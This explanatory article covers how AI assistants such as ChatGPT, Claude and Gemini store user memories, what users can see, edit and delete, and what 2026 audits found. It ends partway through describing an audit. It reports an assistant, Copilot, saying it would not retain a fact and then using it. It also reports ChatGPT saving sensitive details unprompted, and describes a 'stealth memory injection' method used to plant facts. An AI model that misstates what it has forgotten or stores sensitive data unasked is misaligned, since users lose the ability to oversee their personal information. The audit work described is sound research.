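# User inspection, editing and deletion of an AI assistant's memory as a form of oversight

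## What does an assistant remember, and where is it kept?

An AI assistant's memory is any information about a user that it keeps after a conversation ends and can use in later ones. Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude have this kind of memory, so a user who once mentioned a nut allergy can ask for a recipe months later and get one without nuts. Most products let users read, correct and delete some of what is kept, and these controls are the main way an ordinary person can oversee what the assistant does with personal information. How well the controls work depends a great deal on where the information is stored, which is usually in several places.

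### Why a model starts each conversation blank

A large language model, the program that writes an assistant's replies, turns input text into output text using its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. After training, the weights stay fixed, often for months. In *Training is not the same as chatting*, the developer Simon Willison (2024) describes such a model as a stateless function, meaning that nothing carries over from one use to the next. He cites an Anthropic engineer's account that the company runs Claude on tens of thousands of servers, which all load the same file, and that the file never changes. Telling Claude something in one chat therefore doesn't change the model.

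Even within a single conversation, a model does not remember earlier messages on its own. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers, describes each request for text as "independent and stateless". To get a model through a knock-knock joke, the developer's program has to send the earlier lines again with each new one. This transcript grows with every turn, but the model can take in only so much text at once (its context window). A new chat begins with an empty transcript.

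Products add memory by storing text outside the model and slipping some of it into the input later. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of these systems, writes the arrangement as two equations. Without their terms for goals and feedback they are:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\; R(M_t, x_t))$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the user's message, $M_t$ is the store of memories at time $t$, and $R$ selects the relevant part of the store. The model $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, uses the message and the selected memories to produce an answer $a_t$. Then $U$ updates the store. The weights $\theta$ have no time index because they don't change during this process. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) likewise says of a similar equation that memory changes behaviour through the retrieved text, without updating $\theta$.

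### One fact, from message to answer

Suppose that in March a user tells her assistant she is leaving her job because of depression and asks for help with the resignation letter. Real products follow the steps described below.

Her message becomes part of the transcript, the model drafts the letter, and the company stores the message and the draft in her chat history. The stored message is a source record, meaning the original text in which she gave the information.

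An assistant with memory needs some way to choose what to keep. In the 2024 version of ChatGPT, the model chose during the chat. *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (Willison, 2024) quotes OpenAI's instruction to the model, which said that any text it addressed to a tool called "bio" would appear in its input in future conversations. In other designs, a background process makes the choice by reviewing many past chats. Users rarely seem to take part. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, examined 12,112 memory entries from 766 ChatGPT users who had donated their data, and found signs of an explicit request to remember in only 0.6% of the entries. The true share could be higher, because a language model did the labelling and a request may leave no sign in the entry, but it would have to be much higher to change this conclusion.

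OpenAI wrote in its 2024 launch announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, that it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless the user asked. Claude does not store health topics by default, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, but users can allow it to. Garimella nonetheless found 23 ChatGPT entries that amounted to medical records, and the ones checked by hand gave clinical details such as drug names and doses. Such filters also apply only to memory entries. If Claude does not save the user's depression, the March chat remains in her history, and on paid plans Claude can search past chats, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

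Suppose the system does write an entry: "User is leaving her job because of depression." This is a derived record, meaning one the system wrote from source records, and it already differs from what she typed. It omits the letter and turns a remark made on one bad afternoon into a standing description. Later updates can change it further. Du points out that in a well-designed system $U$ not only appends entries but also summarises, merges duplicates and resolves contradictions. In Du's example, a user corrects a date format on three occasions and the store ends up with a general preference for DD/MM/YYYY. Similarly, separate chats about poor sleep, a resignation and a doctor's appointment could become a sentence the user never wrote: "User is managing depression and wants less stressful work."

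In May she opens a new chat and asks how to prepare for a job interview. The software can bring back the March information by adding a standing set of notes to the input of every new chat, or by searching for stored text relevant to her question. *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) reports an investigation by Johann Rehberger indicating that ChatGPT was then adding a detailed summary of past conversations to each new chat. Claude's search of past chats appears as a step in the conversation, so the user can at least tell that it happened.

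The remembered details then change the answer. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 post about ChatGPT's memory, shows pairs of answers to the same question, with and without memory. Asked what to buy for automatic flash control in underwater photography, ChatGPT gives a general shopping list without memory, but with memory it names a particular trigger that fits the user's camera, housing and lights. For the woman in the example, an answer without memory might cover researching the employer and practising common questions, while one with memory might also cover how to explain leaving her last job, or suggest that she ask about workload. She may be glad of that, but the entry can shape the reply without the word "depression" appearing in it, and she may never connect the two.

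Willison saw a harmless version of this after asking ChatGPT to dress a dog in a pelican costume. The picture had a "Half Moon Bay" sign in the background. When Willison asked why, ChatGPT said one reason was that Willison had mentioned being there before. A model's explanation of its own output is weak evidence, but the profile that Willison later got ChatGPT to print did include the town.

The May answer and its advice about workload also go into the chat history, where the next update of the store can draw on them. Du warns that because of this loop "one bad write can pollute the store for many steps".

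### From a list of notes to a running profile

OpenAI began testing memory with a small portion of ChatGPT's users on 13 February 2024. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI extended the feature in April to paying Plus subscribers outside Europe and South Korea. That wider release is probably why OpenAI's later history dates the launch to April. Free users had the feature by September. This version stored memories as separate written entries, called saved memories, which users could find on a settings page.

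On 10 April 2025 OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to all of a user's past conversations. It does this through a method OpenAI calls "dreaming", in which a background process goes through the chat history and writes up what seems useful, including things the user mentioned only in passing. Willison had been content with the earlier list, which he could inspect and prune, and objected that the new version "removes that control completely". In June 2026, along with a new version of dreaming, OpenAI gave users a readable memory summary that the system writes and updates from many conversations.

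In August 2025, Anthropic's Claude could search old chats when a user asked. Otherwise, it began every conversation with no memory of earlier ones, according to another developer's analysis that Willison (2025) relayed in *Claude Memory*. Business customers got automatic memory on 11 September 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic lets Claude remember previous interactions to streamline work* (2025). Individual subscribers got it in October. Free accounts got it on 2 March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026).

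In August 2026 Anthropic replaced Claude's memory summary with separate topics that Claude writes during the chat. Deleting a conversation used to remove it from the summary within 24 hours, according to that month's edition of Anthropic's help page, but it doesn't remove the new topic entries. A user who was used to clearing memories by deleting chats would therefore have kept doing so after the change, even though the memories were no longer removed.

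### Five places

The most obvious place to find the user's disclosure is the source record, the March chat. If she also kept the letter as a file in ChatGPT, or connected her Gmail account and emailed her manager about her health, the file or email is a source record too. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists files and connected apps among the things memory can draw on.

Saved memories and summaries record the fact in the system's wording. Both companies store saved entries separately from the original chats, so the line about her depression can outlast the conversation in which she mentioned it.

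A search for the word "interview" would miss the March chat, which never used it. Many systems therefore build a search index by converting each stored passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages on related subjects get similar numbers. The software converts each new question too and fetches the passages with the nearest numbers. Du describes this as the default way of building such a store. An index entry made from the March message is a derived record that nobody can read at a glance. The lists of memories that OpenAI and Anthropic describe on their settings pages contain entries in plain language, not embeddings. An operator who deletes the chat has to clear the index as well.

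Operators keep logs and backups for their own purposes. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. Anthropic may retain content that its safety systems flag or that the law requires it to keep. Operators of large services also routinely back up their databases in case of failure, and a backup would contain whatever the database held at the time, including memories that users have since deleted. Assistants ordinarily don't use these copies to write answers.

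The last place is the model's weights, the numbers set by training. The March conversation doesn't change them, but a later round of training might. OpenAI may use both chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models while a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" is on. If the user's chat were used in training, it could have some effect, probably tiny, on a future model's weights, and there would be no entry to look up or delete. Willison doubted in 2024 that companies want privacy-invading details in their training data, but conceded that they are too secretive for outsiders to be sure. Removing data from weights is the task of machine unlearning, which *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) treats as a separate problem from deleting stored conversations.

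### Removing a record and removing its influence

When the user deletes the line about her depression, she might want the record gone, so that no store holds the fact in any form, or she might want its influence gone, so that the assistant treats her as it would have if she had never mentioned it. Du's notation makes the second goal exact. Let $M'$ be the store after deletion and $M^{\circ}$ the store that would exist if she had not mentioned her depression in March. For answers that depend on stored memory, the influence is gone if, for every question $x$ she might ask, the model is as likely to give any particular answer with $M'$ as with $M^{\circ}$.

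Removing a record and removing its influence on answers can each happen without the other. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option reduces future references to a topic but leaves the source in place, so at best it removes the influence and keeps the record. A deleted memory that stays in a log for 30 days is also a record that ordinarily can't affect answers. In the opposite case, the user deletes the March chat and every entry that names her depression, but an entry saying she wants less stressful work remains. A search of the store for "depression" finds nothing, yet the assistant still steers her away from demanding jobs.

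### Four tests of user oversight

For these products, user oversight means being able to see what the assistant holds, predict what it will do, change it, and verify that the change worked. A product can do well on one of these and badly on another.

To see what the assistant remembers, the woman in the example would need to find every copy of the fact that it can use in an answer. A settings page shows her only some of these copies. OpenAI states that its memory summary may omit details, including some from sources it does not display individually.

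Predicting how an entry will be used is harder than reading it. She could read the entry in April and still not guess that it would affect an answer about interviews in May. ChatGPT now lists sources under some personalised answers, which helps afterwards, though OpenAI cautions that the list may not show every factor.

Changing a memory can mean correcting it, limiting its use or deleting it, and the change has to reach every place the assistant draws on for its answers. In an example from Ohrimenko, a user deleted a fact from the saved memories of Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, and also asked Copilot to forget it. Copilot replied that it would not retain the information but later referred to it, because the fact was still in the chat history.

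The difference between record and influence matters when she tries to verify a deletion. She can see an entry disappear from a list, but that is evidence about only one record in one place. To check for influence, she would need to compare her assistant with one that had never held the fact, which she doesn't have. The nearest substitute is to ask the same interview question in an ordinary chat and in one that uses no memory, such as ChatGPT's temporary chat with personalisation off. That comparison mixes the effect of this fact with that of everything else the assistant holds about her, and a model's replies vary from one run to the next anyway, so she would learn very little from a single pair of answers.

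## What can users see, change and delete?

In the memory settings, users can see a list of everything in Claude's memory, a summary of ChatGPT's that may leave things out, and, for Google's assistant Gemini, a list of only what they asked it to save. These differences largely determine how much work it takes to delete one fact, such as the depression in the running example. Nearly everything known about the controls comes from the companies' own help pages, rather than from audits that test whether the products behave as the companies promise.

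### ChatGPT's summary and its switches

ChatGPT has two versions of memory. The older one keeps a list of saved memories, and the newer one, which OpenAI calls improved memory, relies on a memory summary. Users with access to both can switch between them in the settings without losing any chats.

OpenAI describes the summary as a high-level view. It may leave out details, including any that are "unsuitable for the summary", a phrase OpenAI doesn't define. A diagnosis seems a plausible candidate, in which case the summary could omit what a user most wants to find. If the woman in the example sees nothing about depression in her summary, she can't conclude that ChatGPT has forgotten it. OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT for more detail, but the model writes that reply too, and she can't check it against what is stored.

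She can correct the summary by typing into a text field or highlighting a passage. She can also select "Don't mention this again", which does not delete any source and may add a record. OpenAI's post on dreaming gives "don't bring up Stan again" as an example of a preference that memory should carry forward, and ChatGPT would probably have to keep Stan's name somewhere to follow that instruction.

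OpenAI's help page doesn't make clear how users can delete a single item from the memory summary. Its instructions for removing information include deleting an item from the summary, but none of the actions it lists for the summary does this. Users can make corrections, choose "Don't mention this again", or choose "Delete and turn off memory", which clears everything the summary shows. Users of the older version can delete saved memories one at a time.

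"Delete and turn off memory" does not delete past chats. If the user later turns memory back on, ChatGPT may create new remembered information from the chats that remain. A user who clears the summary but keeps the March chat could therefore see the same fact come back.

Some accounts instead have two switches, "Reference saved memories" and "Reference chat history". Turning off the chat-history switch schedules the information ChatGPT has drawn from past chats for deletion within 30 days. Turning off the saved-memories switch also turns off the chat-history switch, but the saved memories remain until the user deletes them, according to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*.

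The Sources list under some answers can include a past chat, saved memory, custom instruction, file or email that contributed. The user can open the item, mark it as not relevant and, in some cases, delete it. This is probably ChatGPT's most useful control for someone who doesn't know where a fact is stored, since it links an answer to a record. If the March chat appears under the interview advice, the woman learns that it contributed, but she can't conclude from its absence that it wasn't used, because the list may be incomplete.

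### What stays after deletion in ChatGPT

When a user deletes a chat, it disappears from the account at once. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company then schedules the chat for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it keeps it longer for security or legal reasons or has already removed identifying details and unlinked the chat from the account. The 30-day logs of deleted saved memories are separate records.

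Deleting a chat doesn't delete files that ChatGPT saved from it to the user's Library, such as a resignation letter. With the user's permission, OpenAI's web browser, Atlas, also stores "browser memories", which are facts drawn from the pages the user visits. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* explains that deleting all chats leaves these memories in place, while deleting the browsing history removes the memories associated with it. OpenAI filters browser memories to keep out medical records and other private data, but the filter may not exclude a note that someone has been researching less demanding careers.

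ChatGPT's memory controls don't cover "safety summaries". OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes these as short notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier conversations when they may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI keeps them for a limited, unspecified time and distinguishes them from memory used for personalisation. ChatGPT can still use safety-relevant context when memory is off.

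One reasonable argument for this exception is that a person in crisis might delete the context that would help ChatGPT respond safely. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, the notes improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. But the notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contain mistakes, and OpenAI's post describes no way for users to read or correct the notes. A chat about depression and a resignation letter probably wouldn't lead to such a note unless it also suggested a risk of self-harm.

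### Claude's list of topics

Claude's memory has consisted of separate topics since August 2026. Each topic is a short text that users can read, edit or delete by opening Settings, selecting "Your Claude", and then selecting "Manage" next to "Your memory". Anthropic states that this list contains everything Claude remembers, a stronger promise than OpenAI makes about its summary. The promise does not cover the chat history, which Claude can search separately on paid plans.

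To edit a topic, the user describes the change she wants and Claude rewrites the text, according to Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory*. She should reread the result, since the model could misunderstand her. To back up her memories, she can ask for a verbatim copy in a chat, as Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* recommends.

Claude writes topics during a conversation rather than after it, so if a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the new date is available in the next chat. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* points out that this change removes the pause after a conversation when a user might have decided that the conversation wasn't worth keeping. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks, shares the same memory when it runs in the cloud, so a topic can also come from work that the user never thought of as a chat.

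Besides health, Claude leaves other sensitive topics out of memory by default, including race, religion, politics and gender identity. A user can opt in to saving them through a setting, or through a notice that appears the first time Claude declines to save something for this reason. Claude then shows a notice each time it saves a sensitive item. Opting in doesn't apply to earlier conversations, and turning the setting off removes the sensitive items already in memory. Even users who opt in can't get Claude to save government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers or immigration status.

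This opt-in is the most direct protection any of the three assistants offers for a fact like the woman's depression, but it depends on Claude recognising the topic as sensitive. Claude should easily recognise "User is leaving her job because of depression" as sensitive, but a filter could reasonably let through "User wants less stressful work", which doesn't explicitly mention health.

Users can pause or reset Claude's memory. Pausing keeps the existing topics but stops Claude from using them or writing new ones. Conversations held during the pause stay out of memory even after the user turns it back on. Resetting permanently deletes all topics, including those in projects (separate workspaces with their own memory), and Claude starts from scratch. Turning off ChatGPT's memory gives less assurance, because ChatGPT may later draw on any chats that remain in the history.

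Since the August redesign, a topic remains even after the user deletes the chat it came from or the chat's retention period ends. However, a fact that the user removes from a topic should return only if it comes up again in a new conversation, for example because Claude has searched an old one. This is an advantage over systems that rebuild their summary from old chats, where a removed fact can return as long as its source remains.

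### Gemini's saved information and past chats

Gemini users can edit or delete each entry in a list of saved information, but the list includes only what they asked Gemini to save. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives the example "Remember that I don’t own a car". When Gemini uses an entry, it usually adds a "Your saved info" label to the answer, though Google warns that the label is sometimes wrong.

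Gemini also draws on past chats that the user never asked it to save. 9to5Google (2026) reported in February that Google was extending this feature to free users everywhere except Europe. In Canada, Google turned it on by default when it introduced the setting. Under EU and UK law, Google relies on the user's consent for Gemini's memory, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. The notice lists chat summaries and "personalized insights" among the material that Gemini generates, but Google's instructions for removing a fact don't direct users to a list of these derived records.

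Those instructions, as of March 2026, cover facts that Gemini has taken from a connected app such as Gmail. Google tells users to delete every chat containing the information and to disconnect the app. Both steps are necessary because Gemini may otherwise retrieve the information from an old chat or from the app. Deleting the original email may not affect Gemini's answers for days. The method is sound, but a user who wants to stop Gemini from using one email must cut off its access to all of them.

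Deleting a Gemini chat also deletes the files and images made in it, according to the University of Michigan's *Delete and start temporary chats in Google Gemini*, whereas ChatGPT keeps files that it has saved separately. If human reviewers have already read a Gemini chat, Google disconnects it from the user's account and keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it. By default, Google automatically deletes chats after 18 months.

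Gemini has the simplest tool of the three for checking how memory affects an answer. Its "Try without personalization" option regenerates a personalised answer without the user's past chats, saved instructions or connected apps. The woman could compare the two versions of the interview advice without retyping her question. As with ChatGPT's temporary chat, though, she would learn little about the effect of this one fact from a single pair of answers.

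### The controls side by side

The table sets out the controls for personal accounts, according to the help pages and announcements of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | OpenAI's main memory page gives no default for personal accounts | Yes, except for sensitive topics | Yes for past chats at the Canadian launch; consent in the EU and UK |
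| What the user can list | A summary that may omit details; saved memories | All topics in memory | Information the user asked Gemini to save |
| Editing | Type or highlight a correction; edit saved memories | Describe the change to a topic | Edit saved information |
| Deleting one item | Yes for saved memories; unclear for the summary | Yes, by topic | Yes for saved information; for facts from connected apps, delete all chats containing them and disconnect the app |
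| Effect of deleting a chat | Saved memories and saved files stay | Topics stay | Files made in the chat go too; chats that reviewers have read stay |
| Retention after deletion | Up to 30 days for chats, with exceptions; up to 30 days for logs of saved memories | Anthropic's memory page gives no period for deleted topics | Up to three years for reviewed chats |
| Chats without memory | Temporary chat set to "Unpersonalized" | Memory switched off before the first message | Personal Intelligence switched off for the chat |

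Microsoft's Copilot also stores saved memories separately from chat history, and in Ohrimenko's example the deletion removed only the saved memory. In all these products, a user who wants to remove a fact has to consider both the conversation and anything the system wrote based on it.

### Temporary, incognito and locked chats

A user can avoid much of this work by keeping a conversation out of memory from the start. A chat can use old memories, create new ones, and stay in the history. Each mode blocks a different combination of these, so the mode names are easy to misread.

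ChatGPT's temporary chats create no memories and stay out of the history, but they can still use existing memories unless the user chooses "Unpersonalized" instead of "Personalized" before sending the first message. Notebookcheck found this option on a free German account on 29 August 2026, although OpenAI's release notes had mentioned only paid plans, so users can't always tell from the documentation which controls they have. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If the user saves a temporary chat, it becomes an ordinary one that ChatGPT can use for personalisation, even if it began unpersonalised.

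In Claude, a user can switch memory off for one chat before sending the first message. Claude then neither uses nor adds to its memory in that chat. The chat still remains in the history, and Claude can find it when searching from another conversation. An incognito chat stays out of both the history and memory, so it is the safer choice for a conversation about depression.

When a user switches off Personal Intelligence for a Gemini chat, Gemini's answers in that chat ignore the user's past chats and connected apps, but Google still saves the conversation and may use it to personalise another chat. Google doesn't use temporary chats to personalise other chats, and it keeps them for 72 hours.

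OpenAI added locked chats in October 2026. Locking a chat puts it behind a PIN and hides it from the ordinary history and search, according to the *ChatGPT release notes*. New messages in a locked chat don't personalise other chats, but locking doesn't remove anything ChatGPT had already remembered. If the woman locked the March chat in April, someone borrowing her phone couldn't easily open it, but ChatGPT could still use what it had learned in March.

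### Accounts that belong to an employer

At work, a user's employer also has some control over memory. The owners of an organisation's Claude account decide whether memory is available, but they can't turn it on for an individual member. In most organisations created since 31 October 2026, memory is on by default for each member, while in older ones it stays off until the member turns it on.

In August 2026, Anthropic warned that an owner turning memory off would permanently delete the memory of everyone in the organisation. By late November, turning it off only stopped Claude from using and saving memories. The entries remain, and Claude can use them again if the owner turns memory back on. This protects members from losing months of context when an owner turns memory off. But while it is off, members can't view or delete their own entries, and data exports still include them.

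Employers may be able to read those entries. Anthropic's help page states that owners "can't view or edit a user’s individual memories", but also that standard exports of conversation history include memory entries. The August edition was more explicit, describing all memory as "exportable by admins". By November that wording remained only in the section for organisations still on the older version of memory. The statements are consistent if owners have no screen for browsing a member's memory but can read it in an exported file. Anthropic doesn't say this explicitly, and an employee deciding what to tell Claude would be wise to assume that her employer could read it.

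Enterprise accounts log when an owner turns memory on or off for the organisation, but they don't log individual members' edits. An employee can therefore correct an entry about her health without leaving a log entry for her employer to find. But if Claude gave bad advice because of a false memory that someone later corrected, the log wouldn't show what the entry had said or when it changed.

Private modes also offer less privacy on work accounts. Owners of an organisation's Claude account can export incognito chats, which Anthropic keeps for at least 30 days for safety purposes. Eligible ChatGPT Enterprise customers can retrieve employees' temporary chats for 30 days through a compliance tool. Any retention rules an organisation has set for Gemini in Google Vault, Google's archiving service, also cover temporary and deleted chats, according to Google's *Control temporary chats and chat deletion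 in the Gemini App*. Gemini shows users a message that administrators may still see this activity.

Improved memory is off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare. OpenAI tells users not to enter patient information when using it, because OpenAI's contract for handling such data under US health-privacy law does not cover the feature.

### Removing one fact from ChatGPT

Suppose the woman from the running example now wants ChatGPT to forget her depression. She wrote about it in the March chat, kept the resignation letter as a file, and emailed her manager from a Gmail account that she later connected. The interview chat in May may contain advice based on the same fact. These are the steps:

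1. Open Settings, then Personalization, then Memory, and read the memory summary. Note every line that could come from the March chat, including lines such as "wants less stressful work" that don't mention depression.
2. Find the March chat in the sidebar, click the three dots beside its title, select Delete and confirm. Do the same for the May chat and for any others that contain the fact, including archived and locked chats.
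3. Delete the letter from Library, or from Space, which replaces Library on some accounts.
4. Delete the email to her manager, or disconnect Gmail. Disconnecting stops future access but leaves any chat in which ChatGPT has already used the email, so those chats have to go as well.
5. Open the list of saved memories, if the account has one, and delete each entry that states the fact or follows from it. Check the custom instructions too, in case she mentioned it there.
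6. Return to the memory summary and remove whatever remains. If there is no way to delete a single line, enter a correction that doesn't repeat the word "depression", or use "Delete and turn off memory" and lose the rest of the summary as well.
7. If she uses Atlas with browser memories on, check those memories and delete the browsing history behind any that are relevant.
8. Allow up to 30 days for OpenAI to delete the chats and for the logs of deleted saved memories to expire.

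The order matters because ChatGPT can create new remembered information from any chat she hasn't deleted. If she cleared the summary first and left the chats until the weekend, the fact might return in the meantime.

She can check the result in a temporary chat set to "Personalized", which can use existing memories without creating new ones, by asking what ChatGPT knows about her career and health without naming the condition. If she asked in an ordinary chat whether ChatGPT had forgotten her depression, she would be telling it again. A reply that mentions depression would show that she had missed something, but its absence would be weaker evidence that she hadn't, since ChatGPT doesn't bring up everything it remembers each time.

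### Removing the same fact from Claude

Under the default settings, Claude shouldn't have saved her depression as a topic, but it may have saved her resignation or her wish for less stressful work. If she opted in to sensitive topics, the diagnosis may be there too. She would need to do the following:

1. Open Settings, select "Your Claude", then "Manage" next to "Your memory", and read every topic, including those about work.
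2. Delete any topic that exists only because of the fact. Where a topic also contains things she wants to keep, ask Claude to remove the relevant part and reread the result.
3. If the March chat took place in a project, check that project's own memory as well.
4. Delete the March chat, the May chat and any others containing the fact. On a paid plan, Claude could otherwise find them by searching.
5. Look through the topics once more, in case Claude saved something new while she was making the changes.

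Turning off "Include sensitive topics in memory" would be quicker than editing topics one by one, but it removes every sensitive item, possibly including the nut allergy she wants Claude to remember. It would also leave her chats unchanged. Turning off "Search and reference chats" would stop Claude from finding the March chat, but the chat would stay in her history.

She may have more copies if she has moved between assistants. Claude can import memories that another assistant has written out, and Gemini can import a full chat history as a ZIP file, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. Deleting the fact from ChatGPT doesn't remove copies she has given to Google or Anthropic, so she would have to delete those separately. If her Claude account belongs to an employer that has turned memory off, she can delete her chats but can't open the list of topics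 until an owner turns memory back on.

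## What have audits of commercial assistants found?

The companies' help pages describe how memory controls should work, and in 2026 several outside research groups checked the controls. Some read the memories in real users' data exports. Another group told five assistants facts about invented people, deleted everything and tried to get the facts back. The exports give solid evidence that users had rarely asked ChatGPT to save the memories it saved. The tests with invented people suggest that memory pages list only about half of the facts an assistant can recall when asked about each one directly, and that assistants can still recall some facts after deletion. The deletion result is the least certain, because the auditors waited only two days and had no comparison accounts that had never held the facts.

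### Who asked for the memories?

EU law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed copies that 80 ChatGPT users had obtained and donated to research. Most of the donors lived in Europe or the United States, and each had held at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT. The exports include the messages ChatGPT sent to "bio", its memory tool, so the researchers could match each saved memory to the user message just before it. They found 2,050 memories belonging to 65 of the users. In conversations that produced at least one memory, about one in eleven user messages led to a memory.

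They detected requests by searching those user messages for expressions such as "remember", "note that", "store", "save", "add to memory" and "forget". Only 84 memories (4%) followed a matching message. ChatGPT wrote the other 96% without a detected request.

A search like this can miss requests. "Keep in mind that I'm vegetarian" contains none of the listed expressions. If a user asked the assistant ten messages earlier to keep track of everything about her job search, her latest message may not contain any of them either. The expressions are all in English, but 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. The search could also count too many requests, since people use "save" and "note that" for many other purposes.

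Language probably isn't a serious problem when counting users' requests to save a memory. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) searched for requests in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings, and found that 4.64% of 7,051 entries followed one. The entries came from 766 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Garimella's study, also of 766 users, used a language model to look for requests and found them behind 0.6% of entries. The donors are probably the same people, since Zaman and Hoque drew on a donation project that Garimella had co-written a paper about. If so, the two studies aren't independent, but comparing them still suggests that word searches find too many requests rather than too few. Even if Dash and colleagues missed half of all requests, ChatGPT would still have written 92% of the memories without one.

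The users didn't necessarily object. OpenAI's help page stated at the time that ChatGPT might save useful details on its own, and someone who tells an assistant "I prefer work life balance" may be glad to have it saved. In that example, from Dash and colleagues, ChatGPT also displayed a notice that it had updated its memory. But when Zaman and Hoque tried the feature, the notice didn't appear every time, so a user who relied on it would have missed some entries.

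### Sensitive facts and states of mind

Dash and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o label the memories using definitions from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It classified 28% of them as containing personal data, such as names and financial details, and 7% as containing "special category" data, such as information about health, religion or sex life, which the GDPR protects more strictly. Special category data appeared in the memories of 54% of participants, and 35% had a memory about their health.

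OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT shouldn't save sensitive details on its own initiative. About 140 of the 2,050 memories (7%) were sensitive, but a word search found only 84 requests to save anything, so ChatGPT probably saved more than 50 of the sensitive memories without being asked.

The percentages are rough, however. When two of the researchers labelled 100 memories by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with GPT-4o only 74% of the time. The 28% is also much lower than the share that would count as personal data under the GDPR, which covers any information relating to an identifiable person. Nearly everything in an account's memory relates to the account holder, but GPT-4o's instructions treated facts such as a language preference as non-personal. The 28% is therefore closer to the share of memories that contain identifying details.

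Zaman and Hoque found 135 entries, or just under 2%, about stigmatised conditions such as mental illness or drug use. This count is more informative than their more alarming report of health data in 41% of entries. Most of those were ages, genders and occupations. Their classifier also gave 82% of all entries its lowest risk score, which was meant for entries with no personal health data, so the 41% and 82% figures can't both be right.

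GPT-4o also labelled 52% of the memories in the *Self-Portrait* data as containing psychological information. The category covers desires, intentions, emotions, beliefs and other mental states, and GPT-4o's labels for it matched the human labels 93% of the time. Most of this information is less intimate than "psychological" suggests. Desires, which include ordinary preferences and goals, appeared in 73% of these memories, and emotions in 14%, or about 7% of the whole set. Still, a desire can reveal a lot, as "User wants less stressful work" does in the running example.

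### Did the memories match what people said?

The study's most reassuring figure is that 84% of memories are "directly grounded" in the users' own context. It doesn't mean quite what it seems to. For each memory $m$ and each body of earlier text $C$, Dash and colleagues computed

$$\text{match}(m, C) = \frac{\text{number of words in } m \text{ that also occur in } C}{\text{number of words in } m}$$

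The 84% is the average of this fraction when $C$ is the user's whole history. A history of several hundred conversations contains most common words, so a false memory made of common words would also score well. The history also included earlier memories, so a memory that repeated an old mistake would count as grounded. When $C$ is only the message that triggered the memory, the average falls to 47%. Some of that drop occurs because people spread information over several messages, not because the memories are false.

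A better test of accuracy was to ask GPT-4o how well each memory followed from what the user had written. Given the full history, it rated 77% of memories as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Two of the researchers checked 50 ratings and agreed with about 94% of them. Some of the low ratings are unfair because GPT-4o couldn't see files users had uploaded. Others reflect guesses by ChatGPT. A request for bands like Nirvana became "User likes Nirvana." A request for cheap meals that would give more energy became a note that the user wants to improve his energy levels through his diet, which is plausible but treats a single request as a lasting goal.

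Users who had any memories had about 32 each on average. At these rates, a typical list would contain two or three entries without good support, few enough for a user to correct by hand if she read the list.

The same researchers built a tool that rewrites a message before the user sends it, so that the assistant has less to remember. It turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a question about strategies for quitting cannabis. In a test on 36 messages, human judges found that nearly all the rewritten messages revealed less about the user, and that about nine in ten remained as useful. The tool would work for general questions, but it would be less help to the woman drafting a resignation letter, who has to explain her situation to get a letter she can send.

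All of these findings concern ChatGPT's older list of saved memories. OpenAI introduced its new system after the study (Yildirim, 2026, *AI Chatbots Are Building an ‘Algorithmic Self-Portrait’ of You*). Zaman and Hoque say that, as far as they can tell, OpenAI's data exports no longer contain memory entries. If they are right, nobody can repeat these studies on the new memory summary, and outsiders have to ask ChatGPT what it remembers.

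### Five assistants and two invented people

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, Luka's companion chatbot. They ran the tests on free accounts in June and July 2026. They invented two people and wrote down about 83 attributes for each, including names, passport numbers, diets, debts, illnesses and histories of self-harm.

An assistant might answer correctly by guessing, so the researchers had a language model produce rare but plausible values, such as an uncommon chronic illness in a young adult, and rejected obvious number patterns. The idea comes from "canaries", unusual strings that researchers plant in a model's training data to test whether the model has memorised them.

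The researchers gave the accounts the facts in one of two ways. In ordinary chats, the invented person mentioned them in passing during everyday tasks, with typos, and never asked the assistant to remember anything. In the pasted-text version, the person pasted in a document, such as an old email or a personal note, that contained the facts and words such as "remember", then asked for a summary or a rewrite. The researchers call this "stealth memory injection".

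They then questioned each assistant under three settings: with all memory in place, with the chats deleted but the separate memory store kept, and with both deleted. They used these kinds of question, repeating each experiment three times:

- a broad question, such as "What do you remember about me?"
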